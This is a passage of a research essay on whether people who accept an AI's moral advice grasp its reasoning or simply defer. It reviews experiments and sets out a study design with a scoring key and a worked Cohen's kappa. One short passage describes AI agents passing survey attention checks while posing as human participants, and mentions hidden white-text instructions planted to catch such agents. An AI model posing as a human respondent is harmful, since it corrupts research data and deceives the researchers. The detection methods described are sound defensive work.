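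Before the advice, people's answers were on the altruistic side of the slider. In the groups that read good reasons or no reasons, the average then fell from 25.3 to 16.9, and Landes and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups. The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, while the absurd reasons moved them about 7 points towards the altruistic one.

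Participants noticed the good reasons. They were more likely to agree that AdviceAI had backed up its recommendation when it gave good reasons than when it gave none, and they reported more rethinking. But their judgments did not shift reliably further. So a person may sincerely say that an argument made her think again when a bare recommendation would have shifted her judgment about as much.

Landes and colleagues conclude that people were deferring, though not blindly. They argue that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and follow it unless something is obviously wrong. They compare this with using AI to write code, where a user may glance over the code for obvious faults and then run it without forming any real opinion about whether it will work. Advice with good reasons and advice with a neutral restatement both passed this sort of check, but advice that mentioned squirrels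 did not.

The account explains why absurd reasons failed to persuade, but not why they backfired. Someone who realizes that an adviser is talking nonsense can ignore the advice and keep her original answer. Landes and colleagues had not predicted the reversal and advise caution about it. Participants may have wanted to distance themselves from a ridiculous adviser, or they may have inferred that the case for selling must be weak if this was the best anyone could say for it. The second would be a crude way of judging by reasons. No participants answered the dilemma twice without advice, so it is also unclear how far answers would have drifted on their own.

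### The footbridge with and without an argument

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2026), in *Justification optional*, reached a similar result with a much graver choice. They presented 1,269 people with the footbridge dilemma and advice from an early version of ChatGPT. The advice was for or against the sacrifice and came with or without a justification. They attributed it to either ChatGPT or a human moral adviser, which made eight groups in all.

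The advice influenced people's verdicts, but those who read a justification were no more likely to accept the advice than those who read none. This was true whether they thought the adviser was ChatGPT or a person. An earlier version of the paper was titled *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025). The published title uses the weaker phrase "can still influence" instead of "drives".

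The human adviser's reasons made no more difference than ChatGPT's, so Krügel and colleagues suspect that the explanation has little to do with AI. Advice may give people an easy way out of a dilemma. Someone who can't bear to choose between pushing the man and letting five people die may be relieved to get any answer. She could then accept it without thinking the adviser is wise, and might have accepted the result of a coin toss almost as readily. Her acceptance would show neither understanding nor the trust that Eleanor has in her friend.

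The experiment had no group without advice, and Krügel and colleagues did not ask people for a verdict before giving the advice. They could therefore show that verdicts differed with the advice people received, but not how many people had changed their minds. Landes and colleagues, who learned of the experiment while revising their own paper, regard it as support for their conclusion.

### A study in which reasons seemed to help

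*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* found that reasons made a difference. Of the 165 participants, all but a control group heard answers to eighteen moral dilemmas before giving their own. Some heard an AI give only its answer, some heard it add a sentence or two of philosophical justification, and some joined a video call in which six people working for the researchers all gave the same answer. The AI was really a person playing recordings in a robotic voice. On twelve of the dilemmas, the answers participants heard went against what people would normally say.

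The researchers scored conformity on an index where, they say, lower numbers mean more conformity. The average was 1.56 for people who heard only the AI's answers, 1.23 for those who also heard its reasons, and 1.12 for those who faced the human majority. Each group had about 41 people, and the difference between the two AI groups was large, at 0.8 standard deviations.

It is unclear what the index measures. The researchers describe it as the distance between a participant's answers and those of the control group, and they chose AI answers that would contradict the control group. Participants who moved towards the AI should therefore have scored higher, not lower. The researchers also describe the AI's answers as opposed to utilitarian ones, which favour saving the greater number, but later conclude that its reasoning made people more utilitarian. The reasoned messages were also longer. Until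 someone clarifies the scoring, this result is weak evidence against the two larger experiments.

Even a sound result of this kind would not show that people had understood the reasons. One of the AI's justifications cited the principle of double effect, a doctrine about when a good aim can excuse a harmful side effect. A participant might be impressed by that without following it at all. In interviews, the people who praised the AI's intellect had heard its reasons. Those who had heard only its answers tended to dismiss it as a "soulless machine" or as something that needed more training. The reasons may have persuaded people mainly by raising their opinion of the AI.

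*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) explains how that could happen. Some AI models generate intermediate text, called a "chain of thought", before a final answer, and many products show it to users in full or in summary. Text laid out as a series of thoughts makes the system look like a thinker, and so like something people could hand a judgment over to. Lack and colleagues think displayed reasoning increases deference only if people also believe that the system is more capable than they are.

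They offer an argument rather than an experiment, but they cite suggestive evidence from medicine. In one study, some participants who saw an AI explanation that conflicted with known medical facts responded that "the model must know something I don't". These participants did not count the faulty explanation against the AI, whereas the squirrels had counted against AdviceAI. The participants may have found the fault harder to recognise, or they may have thought better of the AI to begin with.

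An argument for a moral verdict is different from a record of how a model reached it. Ruth could learn a good reason not to eat meat from a chatbot that reached its answer in a quite different way. But both the argument and the record look like reasoning to the reader, and both can make a system seem competent. So if people shown an argument move further toward the verdict than people shown only the verdict, some of the extra movement may also be deference.

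### From equal persuasion to deference

The other possible result, in which both groups move equally far, is also hard to interpret. Landes and colleagues found no significant difference between good reasons and no reasons, but this does not establish that the two were equally persuasive. To support that claim, researchers normally use an equivalence test, in which they decide how large a difference would matter and then check whether the data rule out a difference that large. Neither Landes and colleagues nor Krügel and colleagues report such a test.

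In the published figures from Study 3, people who read the bare recommendation moved about 7 points, and the average for that group and the good-reasons group together was a little over 8. The groups were almost the same size, so people who read good reasons must have moved about 10. The margin of error on this 3-point gap is roughly 4 points either way, so the results are compatible with good reasons adding nothing or with their doubling the effect of the recommendation.

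Study 3 was too small to settle this. Landes and colleagues chose their sample to have a good chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation in people's final answers. That is nearly 9 points on the slider, more than the whole effect of the recommendation without reasons.

This comparison involved about 440 people. The footbridge experiment had nearly three times as many, so its failure to find a difference is somewhat stronger evidence that the reasons had no effect. But without an equivalence test, it too can't rule out a modest effect.

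Even if reasons added nothing, it would not follow that people had deferred, because participants given only a verdict can think of reasons themselves. For example, they do not need an AI to explain the appeal of a higher price. A recommendation to take the money may lead a participant to reconsider an option she had dismissed, and she may decide for herself that it has some merit. This would be closer to Rahij pointing at the window than to his telling Sonja that it is raining. The neutral restatement in Study 3 made reconsidering even easier because it repeated both prices.

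When the reasons are obvious, spelling them out may add nothing even for someone who decides entirely on the merits, and it might put her off. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which is about software that plans from its beliefs and goals, not about moral advice, describes an experiment in which people trusted the software less when given a full explanation than when given none. The researchers suspect that long or complicated explanations caused this. They also mention an earlier study by Kaptein and colleagues, who found that explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendation and wondered whether this was because people were being told what they already knew. If an argument convinces some readers and irritates others, the average rate of acceptance may not change.

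The footbridge result is harder to explain by saying that people supplied their own reasons. The considerations on both sides are plain from the dilemma itself and were the same for everyone, yet people's verdicts leaned towards whichever recommendation they had received. They may well have been able to give reasons for their verdicts, but something about the advice must have influenced which reasons they would give. Deference would explain this, and so would the relief of having somebody else choose.

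The good reasons in Study 3 may also have been weak. They came from the selfish advice in Study 1. People who read that advice rated its quality 39 out of 100 on average, while those who read the altruistic advice rated it 79. Participants in Study 3 could see that the reasons were better than none, but that is a low standard. An argument that people found strong might have influenced them more than a bare recommendation.

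Selfish advice could also be unusual because someone who is tempted by the higher price and feels bad about her uncle may only want permission, which an AI can give in a sentence. Advice that asks her to give something up might need a better argument, but Study 3 did not test this because it included no altruistic advice. Permission to be selfish can't be the whole explanation, though, because reasons also made little difference to advice about pushing a man off a bridge, where nobody stood to gain.

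It is also unclear how much these participants cared. In the 1970s Langer, Blank and Chanowitz studied what happens when people make a request and give an empty reason for it. According to *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), they concluded that people may be content with such a reason when the inconvenience is small, because they don't examine it unless something prompts them to. Raising the stakes removed the effect of empty reasons but not that of informative ones, according to *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021).

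Participants in the AI experiments lost nothing by agreeing with bad advice. The six lives in the footbridge dilemma are imaginary. A woman who asks a chatbot whether to move her father into a nursing home has much more reason to read its argument carefully. She might find a good argument far more persuasive than a bare verdict, but the experiments provide little evidence either way.

On balance, these experiments make it doubtful that the AI persuaded participants mainly because of its arguments. Deference is a reasonable explanation, especially in the footbridge case, but the comparison cannot establish it. Landes and colleagues go too far when they conclude from the lack of a difference in Study 3 that participants did not appreciate the reasons for themselves.

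### What an average cannot tell us about a person

Suppose an experiment has two groups of 100 people, and 20 people in each group change their minds. In the group given only the verdict, all 20 change as Eleanor would, on the AI's word. The 20 in the group also given an argument might have ignored it and done the same. Or they might all be like Ruth and have found the argument convincing after thinking it through, even though they would have taken the AI's word without one. The two groups would have the same average in either case.

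A larger effect in the group that read the argument would not identify the people who understood it either. Suppose 40 people in that group had changed their minds instead of 20. The argument would then have made a difference, but about half of those 40 might have changed their minds on hearing the verdict alone, and we could not tell from the figures which half. Some of the others might have been responding to an impressive style. Colin, who can follow an argument but agrees because he thinks the chatbot is wiser than he is, would look the same as Ruth.

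Averages on a slider are even less informative. After selfish advice in Study 2, people's answers changed by 22 points on average, counting movement in either direction, but the standard deviation was 27. This suggests that many people barely moved while some moved very far. Those who moved furthest might have been the most trusting participants or the ones who thought hardest about the advice. An experimenter could not tell from these figures alone which of them could judge the next case without asking the AI.

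## Preparing the verdict, the argument and the comparison group

Researchers have to test people individually to find out who could judge the next case without asking the AI. Their preparation determines what they can learn from those tests, and they have to do most of it before anyone hears from the AI.

The laptop dilemma that Landes and colleagues used is a convenient example. Someone agrees to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds that a buyer online would pay $300. Suppose an AI tells participants that it would be wrong to sell to the online buyer, and gives this argument:

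> The seller gave the uncle a claim to the laptop by promising it to him. A better offer does not cancel that claim. It holds unless the uncle releases the seller from the promise or keeping the promise would cause a far more serious loss than the uncle's. The uncle has not released the seller, and missing out on $100 is not such a loss.

This argument and all the figures for it below are invented. Landes and colleagues did not use it, and nobody has tested it on real participants.

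### Recording views and choosing a verdict

Researchers should ask people what they think before giving them any advice. Landes and colleagues did this in their second study and mixed the test dilemma with five others, which made it harder for participants to guess which one mattered.

Their slider worked well for measuring small shifts of opinion, but it did not record a moral verdict. People used it to answer what "should be done", so someone who moved it a little towards the uncle might have thought that the seller had to keep the promise, or only that keeping it would be nicer. For the laptop example, it would be better to ask people whether selling to the online buyer is wrong or permitted, with "not sure" as an option, and then ask how confident they are.

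Some people will already have something like the AI's argument in mind, and asking for reasons at this stage too could help identify them. But people who have written down a defence of their view may be more reluctant to give it up, so one compromise is to ask only a random half for their reasons.

The AI's verdict should be one that many participants do not yet hold, so the laptop dilemma is not ideal. People in Study 3 already leaned towards the altruistic option before they got any advice, though their average also includes a dilemma about a used car. If 60 per cent of people already think it would be wrong to sell to the online buyer, researchers must recruit 500 people to get 200 who don't. The other 300 might still be worth following, since a person can begin to defer to the AI on a view she already holds, but they can't show what changed anyone's mind.

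The 200 people selected this way will include some who were nearly undecided or clicked carelessly, and who would answer differently next time whatever anyone told them. A small group that answers twice with no advice in between would show how many people do this.

### Writing the answer key

The advice GPT-4o wrote for Landes and colleagues in favour of the uncle would be hard to build a test on. Its reasons were trust, integrity, the uncle's gratitude, and the prospect of more joy for the seller than the money would bring. These may be decent reasons, but with no indication of when they would stop applying, it is unclear what someone who understood the advice should conclude about a different case.

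The invented argument has definite premises and exceptions, and researchers can list them before they read any answers:

| Part of the argument | Earns credit | Earns no credit |
|---|---|---|
| The uncle's claim | "The seller owes him the laptop because of the promise" | "Family comes first" |
| The better offer | "More money doesn't change what the uncle is owed" | "Money isn't everything" |
| First exception: release | "It would be fine if the uncle let the seller off" | "The uncle would probably understand" |
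| Second exception: serious cost | "It would be fine if keeping the promise cost the seller far more than the uncle would lose" | "The seller could use the money" |

The third row shows why the right-hand column is useful. Expecting to be forgiven for breaking a promise is different from being released from it, but a hurried reader might confuse the two because GPT-4o's advice for the selfish option suggested that the uncle would probably understand.

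The key records what follows from the argument, even if the argument is wrong. A participant might think, as a philosopher could, that promises have more exceptions than these two, and so explain the argument perfectly but reject it. That participant should get full marks for grasp. The phrase "far more serious" is vague. It excludes a loss of $100 and includes losing one's home, but sensible people who accept the argument will disagree about some losses in between. Researchers should either avoid those cases or mark them in the key as having no right answer.

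### The verdict-only group

Researchers can now split the 200 people at random. Half get the verdict with the argument, and the other half, the verdict-only group, get just the verdict, from the same AI and in the same words.

A bare verdict is much shorter than an argument, and people may take length as a sign of care. Landes and colleagues used a neutral restatement as padding, but it was rather stilted ("a family member, in this instance, your uncle, has proposed a financial transaction"), and clumsy writing might lower people's opinion of an adviser. Researchers with the budget could have two verdict-only groups, one with padding and one without. The padding should not dwell on the promise, since that would hint at the argument.

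The verdict-only group should also take every later test. Suppose 40 of its 100 members explain, without help, that the seller owes the uncle the laptop. The same explanation from someone who read the argument is then poor evidence that she learned it from the AI. If only two members mention that the uncle could release the seller from this obligation, the same point from someone who read the argument is much stronger evidence that she learned it from the AI.

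### Crossing verdicts with reasons

A verdict-only group shows what happens when the reasons are missing. Researchers can also keep the verdict and change the reasons. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) did this with eight everyday dilemmas in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. Each dilemma involved two conflicting values, and the language model GPT-5.5 wrote four replies to each dilemma, using each value to support each option.

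In one dilemma, a woman must choose between going to her best friend Maya's thirtieth birthday party and staying home to prepare a presentation. Two replies recommended the party, one because Maya had always been there for her and the other because going would show that she could perform under pressure. Two others recommended staying home, one because the presentation was a test of her competence and the other because she was too worn out to be good company and could care for Maya better another day.

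The researchers recruited 121 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant filled in a questionnaire about their values and then saw three AI advisers. One recommended the option that the participant's values favoured and argued from the value the participant ranked higher. Another recommended the same option but argued from the other value. The third argued from the higher-ranked value but recommended the opposite option.

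Park and colleagues also checked that readers would see the intended reasons. They asked 42 annotators, who did not know what each reply was meant to convey, which option it recommended and which value it emphasised. The annotators identified the intended option 98 per cent of the time and the intended value 94 per cent. (The paper also gives 92 and 88 per cent for the two kinds of reply that should make up that 94. Both are lower than 94, so the figures can't all cover the same replies.) The researchers also checked whether annotators recognised a value less often when they did not share it, which would have made the replies clearer to some participants than to others.

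Annotators were less sure that the reasons differed when they compared two replies that recommended the same option. Their ratings averaged 3.02 on a scale from 1 (same reason) to 5 (clearly different reasons). People seem able to name the value behind a piece of advice when given two values to choose from, without finding the advice very different from other advice that reaches the same conclusion.

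When asked which adviser they would want to consult about a similar decision, participants chose the one that shared only their reasons 40 per cent of the time, the one that shared both their reasons and their decision 31 per cent, and the one that shared only their decision 29 per cent. This preference faded when they picked advisers for new tasks without seeing what the advisers would recommend. They also became less willing to use any adviser, choosing none 12 per cent of the time when the task was to consult one and 38 per cent when it was to let one act on their behalf.

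This suggests that people notice reasons and care about them, even when they dislike the conclusion. But the study measured which adviser participants chose, not understanding. They did not have to accept or explain any advice, and someone might choose an adviser for its unfamiliar view and then ignore what it said. The researchers also inferred each person's favoured option from the questionnaire instead of asking. Someone who values friendship above achievement might still have favoured staying home, in which case the adviser classed as disagreeing with her actually agreed.

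In the laptop example, the crossed design could add a group that reads that the seller should keep the promise because people who break promises get a bad name. Annotators would then check that readers find the uncle's claim in the original argument but not in the reputation argument or the verdict-only text.

### Testing at once or later

A person tested straight after reading the argument can repeat much of it from memory. Three weeks later she will have forgotten most of the wording, and if she can still explain why the seller should keep the promise, she has probably worked it out again. So passing a delayed test is better evidence of understanding than passing an immediate one.

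Failing a delayed test is weaker evidence that a participant didn't understand the argument. She may have followed it, been convinced by it, and since forgotten it. She may also have talked to friends or asked a chatbot in the meantime. Some participants will not return for the test.

Nobody knows how long the effect of AI moral advice lasts. Landes and colleagues tested people in only one session, and they suspect the shifts they found may be short-lived because people seemed to be responding to surface features of the advice. They contrast this with a study by Costello and colleagues, in which conversations with ChatGPT reduced belief in conspiracy theories by a fifth on average, and the reduction had not changed significantly two months later. If Landes and colleagues are right, retesting people after a delay could help to tell understanding from deference, but no study seems to have checked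 this for moral advice.

Testing the same people twice is a flawed solution because the first test makes them think about the argument, which teaches them something. It is better to test a random half of each group immediately and the rest later, though with 200 people in two groups, that leaves only 50 in each half.

### Scoring by two raters

Researchers then usually have two people separately judge whether each written answer passes, using the key and without knowing which group the answer came from. Otherwise, a rater who expects the argument to help might be more generous to the people who read it.

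Hiding the group from raters is hard because people who read the argument may use words like "claim" and "release". Mixing the answers in random order helps a little. Researchers can check how well the hiding worked by asking raters to guess which group each answer came from.

Suppose two raters score 100 answers as follows:

| | Second rater passes | Second rater fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
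| **First rater passes** | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| **First rater fails** | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| **Total** | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 80 answers, an agreement of 0.80. But two raters who each passed 60 per cent of answers at random would often agree too. They would both pass an answer 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the time and both fail it 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 of the time, which makes 0.52 in all. Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters got beyond that, as a share of how far they could have got:

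κ = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A value of 0.58 is middling, so the raters should probably discuss some practice answers, make the scoring key more precise and score a new batch.

Kappa can be low even when raters agree often. If both raters had passed the same 80 of 100 answers, and each had passed 10 that the other failed, agreement would still be 0.80. But each would have passed 90 per cent of answers, so chance alone would give agreement of 0.82, and kappa would be about −0.11. With so few failures, the scores would give almost no evidence that the raters could recognise a bad answer. Park and colleagues report a milder case. Two language models sorted 200 dilemmas by the kind of value conflict they involved and agreed on 172, or 0.86, but kappa was 0.67. Both models had put most of the dilemmas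 in the same category, so they would often have agreed by chance.

### Answers that a chatbot wrote

Raters cannot correct for an answer that the participant did not write. Eleanor, who takes verdicts on trust, could paste the question into a chatbot and submit an explanation as good as Ruth's. Members of the verdict-only group could do the same and might obtain the argument that the researchers withheld from them, which could hide a real difference between the groups.

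Online studies are vulnerable to AI-generated answers. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that took surveys by itself and passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless participants. He also cites a 2024 survey in which 34.3 per cent of a Prolific sample said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions.

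Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reply to Westwood* that these are different problems. They argue that Westwood showed an agent could complete a survey, but did not show that agents could keep up false identities on a well-run platform. They also argue that researchers already have ways to limit chatbot help. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. One of them works for Prolific, and another used to advise it.

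Later figures suggest that the number of agents depends heavily on the platform. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, used five tests that nearly all verified humans passed. At least one test was failed by 6 per cent of respondents on Prolific, 41 per cent on a service that uses Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and 2.4 per cent of people tested in person. They warn that the tests may miss the people who matter most here, who take the survey themselves but get a chatbot's help with the answers.

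Many participants may be using a language model to answer. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study in which 45 per cent of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Some will have had innocent reasons, but many of the answers looked machine-written, and one said "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". The paper also cites a study in which up to 24 per cent of workers used a language model after being asked not to.

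According to Rilla and colleagues, asking people not to use chatbots and blocking copy and paste both reduce chatbot use somewhat. Researchers can also record typing patterns, or hide instructions in white text that only a machine would read. But participants can get round a paste block by retyping, and newer AI agents may ignore hidden text. Live interviews give the most assurance, but they take a lot of staff time, favour people who speak well, and raise privacy concerns if recorded. In the laptop example, researchers might interview 40 of the 200 people, chosen at random. If their typed answers are far better than their spoken ones, they may have used a chatbot.

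Rilla and colleagues note that drawing attention to AI can make participants suspicious. This is a particular risk when the adviser is itself an AI, so the warning about chatbots should come after people have given their verdict on the AI's advice and before they start writing.

### Language models as raters

Researchers with thousands of answers may want a language model to score them, but Park and colleagues' study of crossed verdicts and reasons gives some cause for caution. They had GPT-4.1-mini rate how clearly two replies with the same recommendation appealed to different values. It rated every such pair in the final eight dilemmas 4 or 5, while the human annotators' ratings averaged about 3. The two questions were not worded identically, but a model that rates distinctions as clearer than people do could credit participants with points they never made.

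A model may also give higher scores to fluent prose, or credit an answer with a missing step because the rest of the argument implies it. If the model that wrote the argument also scores the answers, it might give higher scores to those that echo its phrasing. Adding a second model as a scorer is a weak safeguard, because two models can agree closely while making the same mistakes.

Two people should therefore score a random sample of the answers, and researchers should compare the model's scores with theirs separately for each group. If the model scored answers too high only for people who read the argument, the argument would look more effective than it was.

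## Asking people to reconstruct the argument

To find out whether an endorser grasps an argument, researchers can take the text away and ask her to explain it. By this stage of the laptop experiment, everyone has heard that it would be wrong to sell to the online buyer, half have also read why, and all have given their own verdict. The AI's answer then disappears from the screen, and this question replaces it:

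> A friend knows about the seller, the uncle and the online buyer, but hasn't heard what the AI said. Explain to this friend, in your own words, why selling the laptop to the online buyer is supposed to be wrong.

The words "supposed to be" let people who reject the verdict answer too. Writing for a friend helps because people who write for researchers may leave out what they assume the researchers know. The verdict-only group gets the same question and has to work out an answer.

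### Marking the answers

Two raters give each answer up to four points, one for each of these:

1. **The uncle's claim.** Because of the promise, the seller owes the uncle the laptop.
2. **The better offer.** The extra money does not change what the seller owes.
3. **The exceptions.** The sale would be fine if the uncle released the seller, or if keeping the promise would cost the seller far more than the uncle would lose. Each exception earns half a point.
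4. **The step to the verdict.** Neither exception applies, so the seller still owes the uncle the laptop and would wrong him by selling it to someone else.

The last point is there because people can remember every part of an argument without seeing how the parts lead to the conclusion. Three invented answers show how the marking works. The first comes from someone with a good memory:

> The seller gave the uncle a claim to the laptop by promising it to him, and a better offer doesn't cancel that claim. It holds unless the uncle releases the seller or keeping the promise would cause a far more serious loss, and $100 is not such a loss.

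This answer takes nearly every word from the AI. Raters should probably give it no credit, since the question asked for the participant's own words, but someone who understands an argument perfectly may still repeat its phrasing because they like it. Researchers could therefore ask everyone to explain the verdict again, as if to a ten-year-old, and count the better attempt. Banning words such as "claim" and "release" would also stop participants from reciting the AI's argument, but it would give a hint to the group that saw only the verdict.

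The second answer is a list:

> It's about the uncle being owed the laptop because of the promise, and more money not changing that. It's also about whether he lets the seller off, and whether the seller would lose a lot more than he would.

This answer earns three of the four points. It mentions both exceptions but doesn't say whether either applies, so the friend still couldn't tell why the sale is wrong. That score is misleadingly high for an answer that contains no argument, so researchers should report the fourth point separately as well as the total.

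The third answer earns all four:

> Once the seller said yes, the laptop was as good as the uncle's. Someone offering more is nice for the seller, but the uncle never agreed to bid against other people. Taking the higher offer would be fine if the uncle said "go on, take the money", or if the seller needed that extra hundred to avoid being evicted. But the uncle hasn't said that, and the seller is only missing out on a bit of cash, so the laptop should go to the uncle.

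The AI never mentioned eviction. It also just asserted that a better offer makes no difference, whereas this participant has found a reason why.

### Subtracting what people could already say

Suppose the people who read the AI's argument score 2.9 on average and the verdict-only group scores 1.8. Most adults know something about promises, so the readers would have scored some points without the argument. Because random assignment made the groups alike, 1.8 is a fair estimate of that score. Researchers can credit the argument with only the other 1.1 points.

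Averages for each point show where that difference comes from:

| | Read the argument | Verdict only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncle's claim | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Better offer | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Exceptions | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Step to the verdict | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| **Total** | **2.90** | **1.80** | **1.10** |

In these invented results, nearly everyone can say that the seller owes the uncle something, so we learn very little about the argument's effect from that point. Most of the difference comes from the exceptions and the final step. With 100 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1.2, the margin of error on the total difference would be about 0.3 points either way.

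These averages have to include people who rejected the verdict. Although the people who accepted it are the ones of interest, random assignment did not make those in one group similar to those in the other. People in the verdict-only group accepted the verdict without hearing any reasons, perhaps because they are unusually trusting or because they thought of good reasons themselves, so they may be quite different from people who accepted it after reading an argument.

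Researchers can also infer little about any one person from the difference, though they know more about the people they asked for reasons at the start. If someone initially wrote "family comes first" and later explains that the uncle could release the seller, she probably got that idea from the argument.

### Passing without understanding

People can paraphrase an argument from memory without understanding it. Someone might write that the seller "gave the uncle a right to the computer", which changes the words without showing any grasp of the idea. She might even include the final step because she remembers that the AI did. Croce's student could pass a test on plagiarism in the same way. New cases are a better check because people can't answer them from memory.

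A person can also pass by justifying her view after the fact, with reasons that did not lead her to it. People can be very good at this. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) recruited 160 people walking through a park and gave them a survey on a clipboard. Participants rated their agreement with twelve moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. About half of them rated general principles, and the rest rated topical issues, such as whether governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

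The experimenters rigged the clipboard to reverse some of the participants' answers. Some of the statements on the first page were on a lightly glued slip of paper, which stuck to the back of the board when participants turned the page. This revealed the same statements with their meaning reversed. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden from monitoring email now appeared to have agreed that they should be permitted to. The experimenters asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

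Participants corrected slightly fewer than half of the reversed answers, usually by saying they must have misread the question, and 69 per cent left at least one uncorrected. Three raters, who did not know the original answers, judged which side each explanation participants gave for their answers supported. For 53 per cent of participants, all three raters agreed that at least one explanation argued for the opposite of the participant's original view.

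Indifference can't explain all of this. Participants missed 31 per cent of the reversals even when they had marked the very end of the scale, and those who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing. The arguments also fitted the reversed answers well. The correlation between the raters' scores and the positions people seemed to have taken was 0.71 for reversed answers and 0.59 for genuine ones, so a rater would have had no reason to think the defences of reversed answers were less sincere.

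Psychologists call this failure to notice "choice blindness". Taya, Gupta and colleagues say in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014) that researchers have replicated it in a variety of domains. An endorser who accepted a verdict because the AI gave it could do the same thing when a researcher asks her to explain. She would find it easier than Hall's participants did if she had just read an argument, and she might honestly believe that its reasons had persuaded her.

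Her explanation would still be some evidence of understanding. To argue well for monitoring email, a person has to see something in its favour, even if she had ticked the opposite answer. Hall and colleagues suggest that some participants were open to both sides of complicated questions, so they may already have found the reasons they gave somewhat persuasive. Choice blindness is therefore a strong objection to inferring from someone's explanation why she accepts a verdict, but a weaker objection to crediting her with understanding. Colin, who can explain the chatbot's argument but accepts its verdict on trust, deserves his four points.

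Explaining a view may also change it. Taya and colleagues report that participants in choice-blindness experiments can come to prefer the option they had not chosen, at least shortly after the switch. An endorser who began like Eleanor might find a good reason while writing her answer and end up more like Ruth. Researchers should therefore record people's verdicts before asking for explanations.

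### Why researchers can't just ask

It would be much easier to ask people how well they understand the argument, but people tend to overrate their understanding. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. Participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, apparently because they discovered how little they could explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for the plots of films and for procedures such as following a recipe.

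*Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach et al., 2013) found a similar effect with policies such as a flat tax. When people had to explain in detail how a policy would work, they rated their understanding lower and their opinions became more moderate. Neither happened when people only listed their reasons for or against it.

Only part of this result has held up. In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) closely repeated two of the experiments, one of them twice. Explaining a policy still lowered people's ratings of their own understanding, but it did not make their opinions less extreme.

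These experiments don't show how far people overrate their grasp of a moral argument, which is not a mechanism like a zip. But someone who has just read a clear argument could easily mistake the ease of reading it for understanding. Fernbach's comparison also suggests that listing reasons may not reveal gaps in understanding, which is another argument for the fourth point. A person can write "the promise, the money, the uncle's feelings" without noticing that she can't connect them.

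### When people have nothing to say

Some people give no reasons at all. The best-known evidence comes from an unpublished experiment by Haidt, Björklund and Murphy (2000) with about thirty students at the University of Virginia. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* recounts that the researchers expected students to reason calmly about a story in which a man needs to steal to save the life of someone he loves. They expected students to be sure of their answers but unable to explain them in other cases, such as a request to drink juice that had contained a sterilised cockroach and the story of Julie and Mark.

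Students judged a story about Julie and Mark, adult siblings who have sex once while on holiday, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students said it was wrong, and an interviewer then challenged their reasons, for example by pointing to the contraception if they mentioned inbreeding. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, report that only 20 per cent of students thought the act acceptable at first and 32 per cent did by the end. Many of the others ended up saying that they couldn't explain why it was wrong but knew that it was. Haidt and colleagues called this "moral dumbfounding", and Haidt used it to argue that moral judgments come mainly from intuition.

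If that is right, a blank answer to the laptop question may simply mean that the person believes the sale is wrong and has no reason to give. But Royzman and colleagues suspected that Haidt's students had good reasons that the interviewer had talked them out of mentioning.

They first asked 24 students to rate how believable they found the story, from 0 to 100. The students gave an average rating of 25 to the claim that the siblings' relationship would not suffer, and 20 to the claim that nobody would suffer bad consequences. They then interviewed another 28 students, of whom 21 disapproved. The interviewer told nearly all of the 21 that no harm had occurred or would occur. None of them changed their verdict, but the average number of reasons the disapproving students chose from a list of five fell from about 2 to 0.3. Fifteen of the 21 said at some point in the interview that they had no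 strong reason and just felt it was wrong.

Yet at the end all 21 still expected bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to 17 students, every one agreed that they should not have dropped their reasons. Most said they had felt under pressure, or had thought they were meant to assume that nobody was harmed. Some had dropped reasons that the interviewer's point could not refute, such as that the siblings could have been hurt. Most people would similarly call drunk driving wrong even if the driver got home without harming anyone.

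In their last study, Royzman and colleagues looked for students who really had no reasons. Of 53, only 14 believed both that the act was harmless and that breaking a moral norm was acceptable when it harmed nobody. Four of these 14 had nevertheless said the act was wrong. After a further interview, only one still held that position and couldn't resolve the conflict.

In *Reasons or rationalizations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues replied that agreeing with a reason doesn't show that a judgment was based on it. In their example, Pat doesn't want to go swimming because getting changed and dried is too much effort. His friend adds that a surfing competition will have made the place crowded, and Pat says, "Yeah exactly!", though the crowds had nothing to do with his decision. McHugh and colleagues also pointed out that the final interviews, which reduced the four cases to one, put social pressure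 on people to be consistent.

The researchers ran a computer version with 110 people, and 20 of them chose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". Like Royzman and colleagues, the researchers first excluded everyone who had agreed with a principle that could justify condemning the siblings, and no cases of dumbfounding remained. They then excluded only people who had both agreed with such a principle and mentioned it in their own written answer. That left 52 people, of whom eight were dumbfounded.

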